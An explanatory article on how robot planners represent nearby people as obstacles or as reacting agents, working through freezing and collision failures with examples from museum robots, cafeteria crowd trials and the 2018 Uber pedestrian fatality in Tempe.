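# Robots that plan around people as obstacles: collisions, exclusion and how to avoid them

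## What does it mean to plan around a person as an obstacle?

To avoid hitting people in warehouses, hospitals, shops, museums and streets, a robot's software needs some representation of the people nearby, and engineers have to choose what it includes. An obstacle model represents a person as a static or moving shape whose motion does not depend on what the robot does, while an agent model represents a person as someone with goals who observes the robot and reacts to it. Obstacle models are older and still common.

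Robots can harm people through contact or exclusion. Contact means that a robot strikes, pins or crushes someone. Exclusion means that a person loses access to a place, a task or a service because robots there cannot share it with them safely. Measures against contact can cause exclusion. For example, a fence around a robot arm protects everyone outside it but also keeps them away from the work inside.

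### The planning loop and the cost map

A shopper walks towards a robot that is scrubbing the floor of a supermarket aisle. The robot's software runs a loop of four steps. Sensing uses readings from laser scanners and cameras to locate the shelves on both sides and the shopper six metres ahead. Prediction estimates where she will be over the next few seconds. Planning compares the movements the robot could make in that time and chooses one that gets the floor cleaned without coming too near her. Control turns that choice into wheel speeds. The robot carries out only the first fraction of a second of the plan, then starts the loop again with new measurements.

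Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) describe a present-day version in *Bi3*, their dataset of close encounters between people and robots. Their software takes each person's last eight positions, recorded 0.4 seconds apart, and predicts the next twelve, covering the next 4.8 seconds. The controller then samples 2,000 possible trajectories for the robot and penalizes each one for the distance left to the goal, any intrusion into people's personal space, and any crossing of the edge of the workspace.

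Many planners keep their obstacles in a cost map, a grid laid over the floor with a number in each cell for how bad it would be to drive there. *Experiences with an interactive museum tour-guide robot* (Burgard, Cremers and colleagues, 1999) describes the one used by RHINO, a robot that led visitors round the Deutsches Museum Bonn in May 1997. RHINO's cells were 15 centimetres wide, and the cost of entering one was proportional to the estimated probability that something occupied it. The planner gave the destination cell a value of zero and every other cell a value of infinity. It then repeatedly set each cell to the lowest total among its neighbours (the neighbour's value plus the cost of entering that neighbour) until the values stopped changing. Each cell then held the total cost of the trip from there to the destination, and the robot drove towards cells with lower values.

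Such a map assigns the same cost to a visitor and a stool if they fill the same cell with the same certainty. Engineers can make the robot keep a polite distance from people by raising the cost in a ring around each person, as the personal-space term in *Bi3* does, but the planner still treats the person as a shape.

### Five ways to represent the shopper

Stratton and colleagues tested one controller with five different models of human behaviour, on two robots, in a space 3.5 metres square where pairs of people walked back and forth building towers of blocks. Seventy-four people took part. The people and the robot had the same sequence of goals under every model, but their paths differed substantially. The models fall in a rough order, each adding something to the one before, as the supermarket aisle example shows. Suppose the robot drives at 0.6 metres a second and the shopper walks at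 1.2.

At the lowest level, the software does not perceive the person at all. The robot drives down the aisle and collides with her after about 3.3 seconds unless she gets out of the way. Stratton and colleagues included this case because robots that do not react to people are common in industry.

At the next level up, the planner treats her as a static shape six metres away, which at the robot's speed leaves ten seconds to steer round her. Because she is walking towards the robot, it still has only 3.3 seconds. The planner corrects its plan with each new measurement, but always a little late. In a tight space, the same model makes the robot too careful. People get through a crowded room because others step aside, but this planner treats everyone who would have stepped aside as a permanent blockage.

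Constant-velocity prediction forecasts that a person will keep their present speed and direction. As long as the shopper keeps walking, it correctly places the meeting point two metres in front of the robot's starting position. If she stops for cereal, the forecast is wrong until the next measurements come in. Although the method is crude, Stratton and colleagues point to repeated findings that it predicts human walking well and works well for robots in practice.

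On the fourth rung, the software predicts several possible paths for the shopper and gives each a probability. She will probably walk on, but she may stop at a shelf or turn back for something she forgot. The planner then keeps the robot out of places where she has more than a small chance of being. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, a survey of the field by Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2023), traces a wave of this work to the practical trouble that the first robots had in crowds. But the spread of possible positions grows with every second the planner looks ahead, and with several shoppers it can cover the aisle from shelf to shelf. This leads to the freezing robot problem, in which the planner judges every path unsafe and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres.

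At the highest level, the planner models the shopper as someone who reacts to the robot. She wants to reach the milk and sees the robot, and what she does depends on whether it pulls over to its right or stays in the middle of the aisle. *Bi3* gives the example of CoHAN, a planner that computes the robot's path and people's predicted paths together.

Only this last rung is an agent model. A probabilistic forecast still describes a moving shape if the robot's actions can't change the probabilities. Learned predictors are somewhat harder to classify. The Human Scene Transformer, the fourth of the five models in *Bi3*, is a neural network that forecasts the paths of everyone in a scene together. The user study *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) entered the robot into that network as one more walker, so the robot's recent movements influenced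 the forecast for the people. But the network's input was still a record of past movement and did not include the options that the planner was evaluating at that moment.

### What the decoupled objective leaves out

Decoupled planning means predicting people's motion first and then planning the robot's path around the prediction. Coupled planning means working out the robot's motion and people's reactions to it together. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the decoupled version as an objective in her talk *Humans Should Not Be Obstacles*. In slightly simplified notation:

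choose r to maximise E[ U(s, r, h) ], where h is drawn from P(h | s)

Here s is the state of the world (where everything is and how it is moving), r is the robot's future actions and h is the person's. U is the utility, a score for how well things turn out, and E is the average of that score over everything the person might do, weighted by probability. P(h | s) is the forecast, which gives the probability of each human action given the state.

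The utility depends on both r and h, so the planner does take collisions into account. But its forecast isn't conditioned on r, so the shopper's probabilities are the same whether the robot stops, pulls over or speeds up straight at her. A coupled planner uses P(h | s, r), which gives a different forecast for each thing the robot might do.

An example with invented numbers shows how a robot's plan can depend on whether the forecast includes the robot's own action, r. Suppose the aisle is just wide enough for the robot and the shopper to pass if each keeps to a side, and the forecast gives a 30% chance that the shopper will be on the far side when they meet. For a decoupled planner, which leaves r out of the forecast, pulling over and driving on has a 30% chance of a clear passage, so waiting looks better. But if nine in ten shoppers move across once they see the robot pull over, a forecast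 that includes r puts the chance at 90%, and driving on looks better. The sensors, the utility and the shopper are the same in both cases. Leaving r out can also make a robot take too much risk. A planner may send it through the gap behind someone who is walking past because the forecast has her continuing to walk, but the robot's sudden movement may make her stop.

Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, writes that "people can't be treated as just obstacles that move". Robotics traditionally models one agent, the robot, which acts to maximise its reward. Dragan instead models a game between two agents, the robot and the person. Each has a reward that depends on what both of them do, and neither knows for certain what the other is after. In her everyday example, a car starts to merge in front of you and you brake, which an inanimate object would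 not do. Clark (2017), in *The Future of AI Needs To Have More People in It*, quotes her complaint that autonomous cars put pedestrians and human drivers in the same category as rolling balls and windblown plastic bags.

A fair defence of decoupled planning is that the robot keeps replanning. Once the shopper has moved across, the next measurement shows it and the next plan uses the free space. Replanning can make up for a good deal of error in the human model. Dragan describes an online experiment in which 234 people solved route-finding puzzles together with a robot avatar, whose software wrongly assumed a perfect partner. When it recomputed the joint plan each time the person reached a target, the pair finished significantly faster than when it stuck to its first plan. The software planned for both partners, so the result supports replanning and not obstacle models as such. But replanning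 only responds to reactions that have already happened, so it has nothing to respond to if the shopper is waiting to see what the robot does and the robot is waiting for a gap.

Coupled planning also carries a risk that decoupled planning does not. The 90% figure holds for shoppers who have seen the robot, but it is far too high for a shopper who is reading her phone. A planner that relies on it will send the robot towards her even though she has no intention of moving.

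### RHINO and MINERVA

The case for the obstacle model rests partly on how well it did in its first public trials. RHINO worked for six days in Bonn. Its successor, MINERVA, spent two weeks in a Smithsonian museum in Washington in 1998. It covered more than 44 kilometres there at speeds of up to 163 centimetres a second, a brisk walking pace, according to *Probabilistic Algorithms and the Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot Minerva* (Thrun, Beetz and colleagues, 2000). Both robots moved among thousands of visitors, and, according to Mavrogiannis and colleagues, their navigation software treated those visitors as non-reactive obstacles.

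Four times a second, RHINO's collision-avoidance module listed the speeds and turning rates that the motors could reach in the next quarter of a second. It ruled out those that would inevitably end in a collision and scored the rest for speed, heading and clear space ahead. When a visitor stepped into its path, the robot slowed down and looked for a way round. If the person stayed put, it added the blockage to its map and, after a few seconds, turned away and took the next-best route. It would have responded to a stool in much the same way. In 47 hours of operation, Burgard and colleagues counted six collisions with obstacles, all at low speed and without damage. They attributed one to a software error about the robot's position, the others to hardware failures and gaps in the hand-drawn map, and none to a visitor moving unexpectedly.

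RHINO's software could pick out people by comparing laser readings with the map. An obstacle in its path that was not on the map was most likely a visitor, so the robot blew its horn. Visitors loved this, and many stepped in front of the robot repeatedly to set it off. The horn was meant to clear the path but gave people a reason to block it, and a planner that models people as obstacles cannot represent that effect.

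Even so, engineers had sound reasons for treating people as obstacles. Some visitors tried to defeat the robot by blocking its way for long stretches, lining up to look like a wall, and trying to drive it towards a staircase. Burgard and colleagues concluded that its safety could not depend on visitors behaving in any particular way. An obstacle model suits that conclusion because it does not rely on the cooperation assumption, which is that people will do their share to avoid a collision with the robot.

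Speed is another reason, and it still matters on modern computers. In *Bi3*, the full prediction and control loop ran 50 times a second with the static and constant-velocity models, 20 times with the Human Scene Transformer and 8 times with CoHAN. Someone walking at 1.2 metres a second covers about 2.4 centimetres between cycles at the fastest rate and 15 centimetres at the slowest. The simple forecasts are worse, but the planner gets new ones about six times as often as with CoHAN.

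The museum record may not fully carry over to other places. Visitors had come to see the robot, walked behind it most of the time, and probably few were in a hurry to get past. A nurse with a trolley in a narrow corridor depends much more on what the robot does next than a family on a museum tour does. Mavrogiannis and colleagues accept that ignoring human reactions has generally been a practical way to avoid collisions, but say it tends to produce behaviour that people find unpleasant to be near.

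### Three faults that look alike

Three different faults can make a robot hit someone or stop in a doorway and stay there, and they have different remedies. Saying that the robot failed to understand people doesn't identify which fault occurred.

The software may fail to detect the person. RHINO's sensors could not detect the glass cases around the exhibits, or the metal plates that lay below its lowest sensor. A laser scanner could similarly miss a child crouching at the bottom shelf of the supermarket. A model of human behaviour doesn't help if the robot hasn't detected the person. The robot needs better sensors, or it needs to move so gently that contact does no harm.

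The software may detect a person but mispredict what they will do. For example, it may predict that a shopper will keep walking when she actually stops for cereal. She would have stopped even without a robot in the aisle, so the error is in predicting her plans and habits. Better forecasts of where shoppers go would reduce such errors, even without modeling how shoppers react to robots.

Or the software may predict well enough how people usually behave in that aisle, but not account for how they react to the robot. The robot's own actions then make the forecast wrong. Dragan's missing term describes this fault, and more data on shoppers walking with no robot nearby will not fix it.

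The three faults are hard to tell apart in a single incident, because the outcome looks the same from outside and more than one can be present. Experiments can separate them. Stratton and colleagues tracked everyone in the room with an overhead motion-capture system at 120 readings a second, which nearly eliminated detection failures and left prediction and planning to explain the differences between their five models. Separating the other two faults requires recordings in which the robot's movement varies, to show whether people's paths change while the forecast stays the same. Many of the datasets that researchers use to train and score predictors, including the widely used ETH and UCY recordings of pedestrians in the street, contain no robot, so a predictor can do very well on them and still have the third fault in full.

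## How does an obstacle model lead to collisions, or to a robot that will not move?

Suppose a robot 0.5 m wide is driving at 1.0 m/s down a corridor 3 m wide, close to one wall. A person, also 0.5 m wide, is walking towards it down the centre at 1.4 m/s. They start 4.8 m apart and approach each other at 2.4 m/s, so they draw level after 2 seconds.

Constant-velocity prediction keeps the person in the centre. Her nearer shoulder is 1.25 m from the robot's wall and the robot takes up the first 0.5 m. That leaves 0.75 m of clearance, so the planner has no reason to slow down.

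### A step to the side

Suppose she starts to drift towards the robot's wall at 0.5 m/s, perhaps because her office door is on that side. She covers the 0.75 m in 1.5 seconds, half a second before the two would have met.

The robot replans many times a second, but it needs time to stop. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) describes a robot that took half a second to stop from 0.3 m/s. Braking at the same rate, a robot moving at 1.0 m/s needs about 1.7 seconds and 0.8 m to stop, and the person covers 2.3 m in that time. To stop by the time she reaches it, the robot must start braking when she is still 3.2 m away, about 0.7 seconds into the encounter. By then she has moved only 0.34 m sideways, less than half the clearance. If the tracking software needs half a second of measurements to distinguish a sidestep from the ordinary sway of walking, the planner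 has about 0.2 seconds left to decide.

### A band that fills the corridor

Engineers can guard against the sidestep by adding uncertainty to the forecast. Suppose the standard deviation of the person's sideways position (the typical size of the forecast's error) grows by 0.3 m for every second the planner looks ahead. A band that contains 95% of the possible positions extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side, so each side widens by about 0.59 m per second and covers the 0.75 m of clearance after about 1.3 seconds.

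The robot and the person will meet in 2 seconds. By then the band will reach 1.18 m to each side of the person and extend 0.43 m into the robot's lane, leaving no more room on the far side of the corridor. A planner that must keep the robot outside the band finds no path, so the robot stops in a corridor where two people would pass each other with 2 m of width to spare.

A single walker freezes the robot only briefly. Once she is 3.1 m away, the meeting is only 1.3 seconds off, so the band fits beside the robot again and the robot can set off after a delay of little more than a second. But if the planner looks 4.8 seconds ahead, as the one in *Bi3* does, and rejects any path with an unsafe stretch, one walker every six seconds is enough to hold the robot in place for as long as people keep coming.

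Roboticists call this growth in the forecast's spread an uncertainty explosion. Trautman's (2013) doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, traces it to the arithmetic of the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving things. For each step into the future, the filter carries forward the existing spread and adds an allowance for unpredictable accelerations. New measurements would shrink the spread, but there are none for the future, so it keeps growing over the forecast.

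### Moving the margin

A narrower band gets the robot moving. When the robot and the person meet, the forecast's standard deviation is 0.6 m, so the 0.75 m of clearance equals 1.25 standard deviations, and the robot moves only if the band is narrower than that. But if the forecast is accurate, there is about an 11% chance that the person has moved far enough over to be in the robot's lane, and narrowing the band does not change that chance.

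In a hundred such encounters, a robot using the wide band stops every time, about 89 times unnecessarily. With the narrow band, it always goes ahead and has to brake or swerve about 11 times. Changing the margin trades one failure for the other, because it affects only whether the robot goes and adds no information about where she will be.

Driving more slowly only partly helps. At 0.5 m/s the robot stops in half the time, but it meets the person later, after 2.5 seconds, when the band is even wider.

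Some researchers, whose work Trautman reviews, keep the spread at the level of the sensor noise however far ahead the planner looks, reasoning that the robot will replan before it gets close. In the corridor, this means choosing the narrow band and relying on the brakes. That may be reasonable for a slow robot with good brakes, but it leaves the robot in the example with the 0.2 seconds calculated earlier.

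### When better sensing would help

A better tracker would unfreeze the robot if the 0.3 m per second growth in the spread comes from measurement error. An error of 0.3 m/s in measuring the person's sideways speed would produce exactly that growth. The tracker would only have to reduce the growth to 0.19 m per second for the 95% band to just fit beside the robot when they meet. Earlier detection also helps with the collision, since each tenth of a second saved in recognising a sidestep can be used for braking.

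Sensing can also fail to locate the robot itself. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) points out that a crowd can hide the landmarks a robot uses to work out its position. An uncertainty of 20 cm in that position reduces the robot's safe clearance by 20 cm, even when people stand still.

But the spread may exist because the person has not yet decided which side to take, or because her decision depends on what the robot does. A sensor might detect a turn of her head or shoulders that gives some warning, but it can't detect a decision she hasn't made, so the rest of the uncertainty remains until she or the robot commits to a side.

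### Freezing with a perfect forecast

Trautman and Krause (2010) go further in *Unfreezing the robot* and argue that people's individual paths and the uncertainty about them have little to do with freezing. They claim that even a robot with a perfect forecast can freeze. Trautman's thesis gives the steps of the argument.

The planner's objective is Dragan's decoupled one with a cost to minimise (the path's length plus penalties for colliding with anyone) in place of a utility to maximise:

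J(f_R) = ∫ c(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) p(f_1, …, f_n | z) df

Here f_R is the robot's path, f_1 to f_n are the paths of the n people, and z stands for the observations so far. Now make the forecast perfect, so that all the probability sits on the paths z̄_1 to z̄_n that people will really take. The average disappears and the cost becomes

J(f_R) = c(f_R, z̄_1, …, z̄_n)

As more people enter the same floor area, their paths cover more of it. Even with a perfect forecast of their movements, the robot's best path gets worse, and at some point no free path is left. Uncertainty in the forecast spreads each person over more of the floor, which can only make the best path worse. A planner with an ordinary forecast will therefore freeze in any crowd where a planner with a perfect one does.

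For example, three colleagues walking abreast take up 1.5 m of the corridor's width. If they are evenly spaced, the other 1.5 m is split into four gaps of 0.375 m each, and the 0.5 m robot fits through none of them, however accurately the planner predicts their paths. When three people meet a fourth person in a corridor, they close up. If these three walk 10 cm apart and 10 cm from the far wall, they leave a lane of 1.2 m, but they make this lane only because someone is coming.

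Trautman's forecast is "perfect" only in the sense that it is right about each person. It stays fixed while the planner tries different paths for the robot, so it leaves out the three colleagues closing up, which a forecast that was right about everything would include. The argument therefore counts against decoupled planning, but it doesn't settle how much a better forecast could help if it took the robot into account.

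It also doesn't show that uncertainty is harmless. With one walker in the corridor, uncertainty alone caused the freeze, and a better forecast would have ended it. Trautman's thesis is more careful than the 2010 abstract and accepts that better individual prediction solves the problem in crowds below a certain density. Average density is a poor guide to where that limit lies, though. Three people in the 14.4 square metres between the robot and its starting gap make a sparse crowd, about 0.2 people per square metre, but their arrangement blocks the way completely.

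A high cost may delay a robot without stopping it permanently, because a robot that can wait will often get through when the crowd thins out. How much the delay matters depends on how long the crowd lasts and what the robot blocks in the meantime.

### Both failures in one cafeteria

Trautman and his colleagues then spent about three months sending a robot through lunchtime crowds at the California Institute of Technology. In each of 488 runs, the robot had to cross 6 m of floor between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. Two of the planners they tested used an obstacle model.

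One planner forecast each diner's path separately, allowing for the several places that person might be heading, and could steer anywhere. It had unsafe runs in 80 of 126 attempts, or 63%. A run was unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone, neither of them was making progress towards avoiding a collision, and an operator stopped the robot, so the figure counts interventions, not injuries. More than half of the runs were unsafe at crowd densities as low as 0.3 people per square metre, and more than 80% at 0.55 and above. Because the forecasts never included anyone making room, the planner had trouble finding a way through the middle and tended to make the robot creep along the walls, where it couldn't steer precisely enough. In one run illustrated in Trautman's thesis, the robot hit a wall while getting out of people's way. The recorded tracks from the same moment show diners walking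 between one another.

The other planner drove the robot straight towards the goal and could change only its speed. It predicted people's positions half a second ahead, ruled out every speed with too high a chance of collision, and chose the fastest one left. By design, it never had an unsafe run. But when the starting density was above 0.55 people per square metre, the robot moved extremely slowly, and in denser crowds it stopped until enough diners had left.

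A planner that assumes cooperation, built on interacting Gaussian processes, was unsafe in 21 of 108 runs, or 19%. Trautman and colleagues conclude that modelling cooperation makes a robot up to about three times as safe. That ratio somewhat overstates the advantage, because the cooperative planner did a larger share of its runs in thin crowds. If it had faced the same mix of crowd densities as the obstacle-model planner, and failed at the same rate at each density, roughly 32% of its runs would have been unsafe, which would make it about twice as safe. Even this estimate relies on very few runs in the densest crowds, where both planners failed almost every time.

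Tests on recorded pedestrians gave similar results. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel tested the dynamic window approach, a widely used method that checks the robot's possible speeds for collisions, much as RHINO's software did. Over 61 runs, the robot came within 21 cm of someone in 32% of cases, compared with 5% for the human walkers, and its route was more than a quarter longer than the human one in 44% of cases. The same planner therefore passed too close to people and took overly long routes. Recorded pedestrians cannot step aside for a robot, so the tests probably overstate how often it would pass this close to people in a real crowd.

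### Frozone and its limits

Even if decoupled planning leads to freezing in a dense enough crowd, a planner can still try to avoid the situations where it happens. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) tried to do this in crowds of up to one person per square metre, without assuming that people would cooperate with the robot.

Freezing can be defined geometrically. Let Ω be the minimum distance that the robot's collision avoidance must keep from everything. If people are standing within Ω of the robot, and each is less than 2Ω from the next, the planner rules out every forward speed. Raising Ω for safety therefore means that more groups of people will block the robot.

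Frozone is designed to steer the robot away before such a wall forms. A depth camera tracks people in a square region ahead of the robot, and the software picks out those whose heading brings them closer. It predicts where each of them will be a short time later if they keep their present velocity, then draws the smallest convex outline around those positions and treats the area inside as a zone where the robot might freeze. For a single person, the zone is a circle. If the robot is heading into the zone and someone in it will be uncomfortably close, the software compares two turns. One clears the zone while deviating least from the direction of the goal, and the other aims at the nearest person's current position. The robot makes the smaller turn. Aiming at a walking person's current position takes the robot behind them, because they will have moved on by the time it arrives.

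This is still an obstacle model, and the improvement comes from acting earlier.

In simulation, the improvement was large. In one test, a pedestrian walked straight at the robot and stopped in front of it. When the pedestrian started 3 m away, all three older methods tested froze in every run, meaning the robot got stuck or oscillated for more than ten seconds. From 4 m, they froze in 81% to 100% of runs. Frozone never froze at either distance.

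Those freezing rates come from encounters with one pedestrian. *Frozone* reports that, with fifteen pedestrians in a straight corridor, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 60% of runs, compared with 10% to 40% for the older methods. In another test, with five people moving at random, one of the older methods did slightly better than Frozone. Above one person per square metre, the software stops applying Frozone's corrections and relies on a learned collision-avoidance policy alone.

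Frozone would also fail with the three colleagues walking abreast, because their zone runs across most of the corridor and the strips at either end are too narrow for the robot. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues accept that their method cannot avoid freezing altogether unless people cooperate. They also note that people generally helped to avoid collisions in the trials with real robots, which made those trials easier. Frozone shows that a robot with an obstacle model can freeze far less often than it would with older planners, but the evidence that this works without people's help comes from simulation.

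It is often unknown how well such results hold in denser crowds. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) observes that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report the densities they simulated, or any tests at densities beyond those used in development.

*L2B* (2020) instead proposes a robot that openly asks the people around it to clear a path, and learns to balance safety against efficiency. This might well work on three colleagues in a corridor, but relying on it could be risky, since museum visitors stood in RHINO's way to hear its horn.

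### The reciprocal dance

Now the robot is also in the centre of the corridor, facing the walker, with room to pass on either side. They both move towards the north wall at the same moment. The robot's tracker measures her sideways speed at 0.5 m/s, and from that one step the robot uses constant-velocity prediction to forecast that she will keep walking towards the north wall. The robot then moves south because that side looks clear, but she has also gone south because she saw the robot coming north.

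Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe this back-and-forth, which researchers call the reciprocal dance, as a common result of ignoring people's reactions. The robot's movement surprises the person, she reacts in a way the planner did not predict, and the two oscillate. Each correction is a reasonable response to the other's last move. At a closing speed of 2.4 m/s, they get 1.2 m closer every half second. If they start 4.8 m apart and make a correction every half second, they have time for four before they are face to face.

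Two people usually get out of this dance because one of them stops, gestures or plainly commits to a side. An engineer can also make the robot switch sides less readily without giving it an agent model. In *Behavioral Conflict Avoidance Between Humans and Quadruped Robots in Shared Environments*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have their four-legged robot score possible places to get out of the way and subtract points for places far from its last choice. If such a penalty is too large, the robot stays on the north side even when the person has also settled on north, and the two approach each other head-on.

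### Turning and reversing

A robot that gives way may move into space its sensors don't cover. The simulated robot in the Frozone tests had a laser scanner that covered 240 degrees, leaving a 120-degree gap, and a depth camera that faced forward. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues limited the angle of each evasive turn partly because a sudden turn could make the robot lose sight of its surroundings.

A robot's shape adds to the risk. When a robot 0.5 m wide and 0.9 m long turns on the spot, it sweeps out a circle about 1 m across. Its corners swing about 26 cm beyond its sides and can hit someone standing close beside it who was clear of the robot before it turned.

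Reversing is the harder case because it is often the polite thing to do. When the robot of Wei and colleagues meets someone in a narrow space, it can retreat, let the person pass and then resume its route. They also changed its path planner so that it could walk backwards without turning round first. In the corridor, this would solve the problem of the three colleagues, provided that nobody is following the robot. If someone is walking 1 m behind it at 1.0 m/s when it starts backing up at 0.5 m/s, the gap closes at 1.5 m/s. She has about 0.7 seconds to react to a move she had no reason to expect. If the robot cannot sense behind itself, it may hit her. If it can, constant-velocity prediction places her in the space it needs. With people in front and behind, the planner then has no path left and the robot freezes.

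### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a natural fallback when no path looks safe. If the walker in the corridor bumps into a stationary robot, the impact comes only from her own speed of 1.4 m/s. In an open hall where people are looking where they are going, stopping is usually good enough.

Stopping is less safe when someone is close behind. If the robot brakes hard, a person following half a metre back at the same speed has little more than half a second to react. Stopping is also less safe where people or vehicles keep arriving, such as at the foot of an escalator or on a road crossing, because the next arrival may be unable to stop. A robot 0.5 m wide that freezes in a 0.9 m doorway leaves a gap of 0.4 m, which is too narrow for a wheelchair and awkward for anyone carrying something. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues note that when a robot freezes, its halting or oscillating may keep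 it from reaching its goal or lead to a collision.

People also have to work out what a stationary robot is going to do. The diners at Caltech could not tell whether a stopped robot was switched off or waiting for them to pass, and Trautman and colleagues found it useful to keep their robot turning on the spot while it looked for a way through. But one diner noticed this and moved round with the robot, always staying in front, so it never found a gap.

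Wei and colleagues point out that a robot without any task can cause the same trouble, because someone walking towards a stationary robot has to change course unless it moves. Their robot steps out of the way and then returns to its place. This requires planning ahead, as braking does. In the corridor, the robot has about 0.7 seconds to start braking if it is to stop by the time the walker reaches it. If it would stop in a doorway, it has to brake earlier or keep going until it is through.

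An evaluation can easily miss this. In the cafeteria tests, Trautman and colleagues counted their stop-and-wait planner as safe in every run. Their safety measure covered collisions and emergency stops, but not the inconvenience to a diner who had to carry a tray around a robot standing in front of the buffet.

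## What do recorded injuries show about how robots misjudge people?

When a robot hurts someone, its software may have failed to detect the person, wrongly predicted what they would do regardless of the robot, or ignored how they would react to it. To tell which, an investigator needs a record of what the software detected and predicted in the seconds before the injury. Investigators published such a record for a test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. For incidents involving an industrial robot in South Korea and delivery robots in Arizona and Estonia, the public evidence comes mostly from police statements, press reports and the companies, which supports much weaker conclusions.

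### A pedestrian in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, experimental software that Uber had installed was driving a Volvo XC90 north on Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph (20 m/s). A 49-year-old woman was walking across the road from the left, pushing a bicycle. The nearest pedestrian crossing was 116 m away. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

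The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the software's forecasts step by step.

The software first classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The class largely determined which goal the software assigned to the object. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of continuing along that lane. The software then used the goal and the object's tracking history, meaning the positions where it had already detected the object, to generate several possible paths. An object classified as "other" had no goal. The software treated it as static and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

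The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, because its design did not account for people crossing elsewhere. It could still use a person's measured speed to predict such a crossing, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded that object's tracking history and started again.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | The car's response |
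|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Static and along the left lane, alternating | None to her; it planned to slow for a right turn ahead |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
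| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm and a plan to slow gradually |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. In the entry at 1.5 seconds, it forecast that she would stay still, so the car planned to pass on her right. That would have been sensible for a parked bicycle, but she was walking to the right.

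Her actual movement was easy to forecast. When the radar first detected her, she was about 10 feet from the kerb of the central reservation. The centre of the car's lane was about 40 feet from that kerb, so she covered about 30 feet in the 5.6 seconds before the impact, a brisk walk of about 1.6 m/s. At a steady pace she would have entered the left lane 3.8 seconds before the impact, and the NTSB places her just inside it 3.9 seconds before.

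Constant-velocity prediction would therefore have placed her in front of the car even without classifying her. If the tracker had kept her positions from 5.2 seconds before impact, it would have had a second of movement to work from by 4.2 seconds, when the car was still about 80 m away. The car could have stopped in about 42 m, even though Uber's software limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second.

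The evidence suggests that Uber's self-driving car failed to predict what the pedestrian was going to do anyway. Its sensors detected her early and the system reported no sensor failures, but it misclassified her, which caused much of the problem. Her reactions to the car probably mattered little. She looked towards it about a second before the impact, but the NTSB could not determine whether she had failed to see it earlier, misjudged its speed or assumed that it would brake for her. Tests found methamphetamine in her blood, which the NTSB thought had possibly impaired her judgment.

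The Tempe crash is hard to blame simply on treating people as moving shapes. The software did use an obstacle model, since its forecasts did not depend on what the car did, but a simpler obstacle model would have worked better. It also assigned goals to objects, which seems closer to an agent model, and those goals overrode or replaced the evidence of where the pedestrian was walking.

### One second without braking

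The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 22 m from the woman. Avoiding her would have required harder braking than the software allowed. The software then held back the brakes for one second, a pause Uber called action suppression, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took control. It did not alert the operator when the pause began.

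Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The width of the safety band in the corridor involves the same trade-off, but Uber relied on a human to act when the software did not. After the pause, the car would brake to its limit only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even when hard braking would have softened the impact.

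Removing the pause alone would not have helped much at that late stage. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, a car that began braking at once, with the force building up only as fast as Uber's limit allowed, would still have hit her at a little over 30 mph. Uber later quadrupled this limit, which would have reduced the speed to a little over 20 mph. More braking time was lost in the preceding three seconds, when the system predicted that she would stay out of the car's lane.

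The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off while its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes weren't designed to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that, with its braking system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran the scenario on a closed course with a motorised dummy and a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

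Uber also changed the software. The new version allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk, kept an object's tracking history when its class changed, removed the pause, and braked to reduce the severity of impacts it could not prevent. In Uber's own simulation, it recognised the pedestrian 88 m away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. When the company returned to public roads in December 2018, it limited its cars to 25 mph, so those tests gave little information about how the new software would perform at the speed of the crash.

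The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, not the forecasts. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. An attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve before the crash site. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one a few months before the crash.

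Inexperience is unlikely to explain the missing goal. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber knew this happened and relied on its operators to handle it, which it had trained them to do.

### A worker in place of a box

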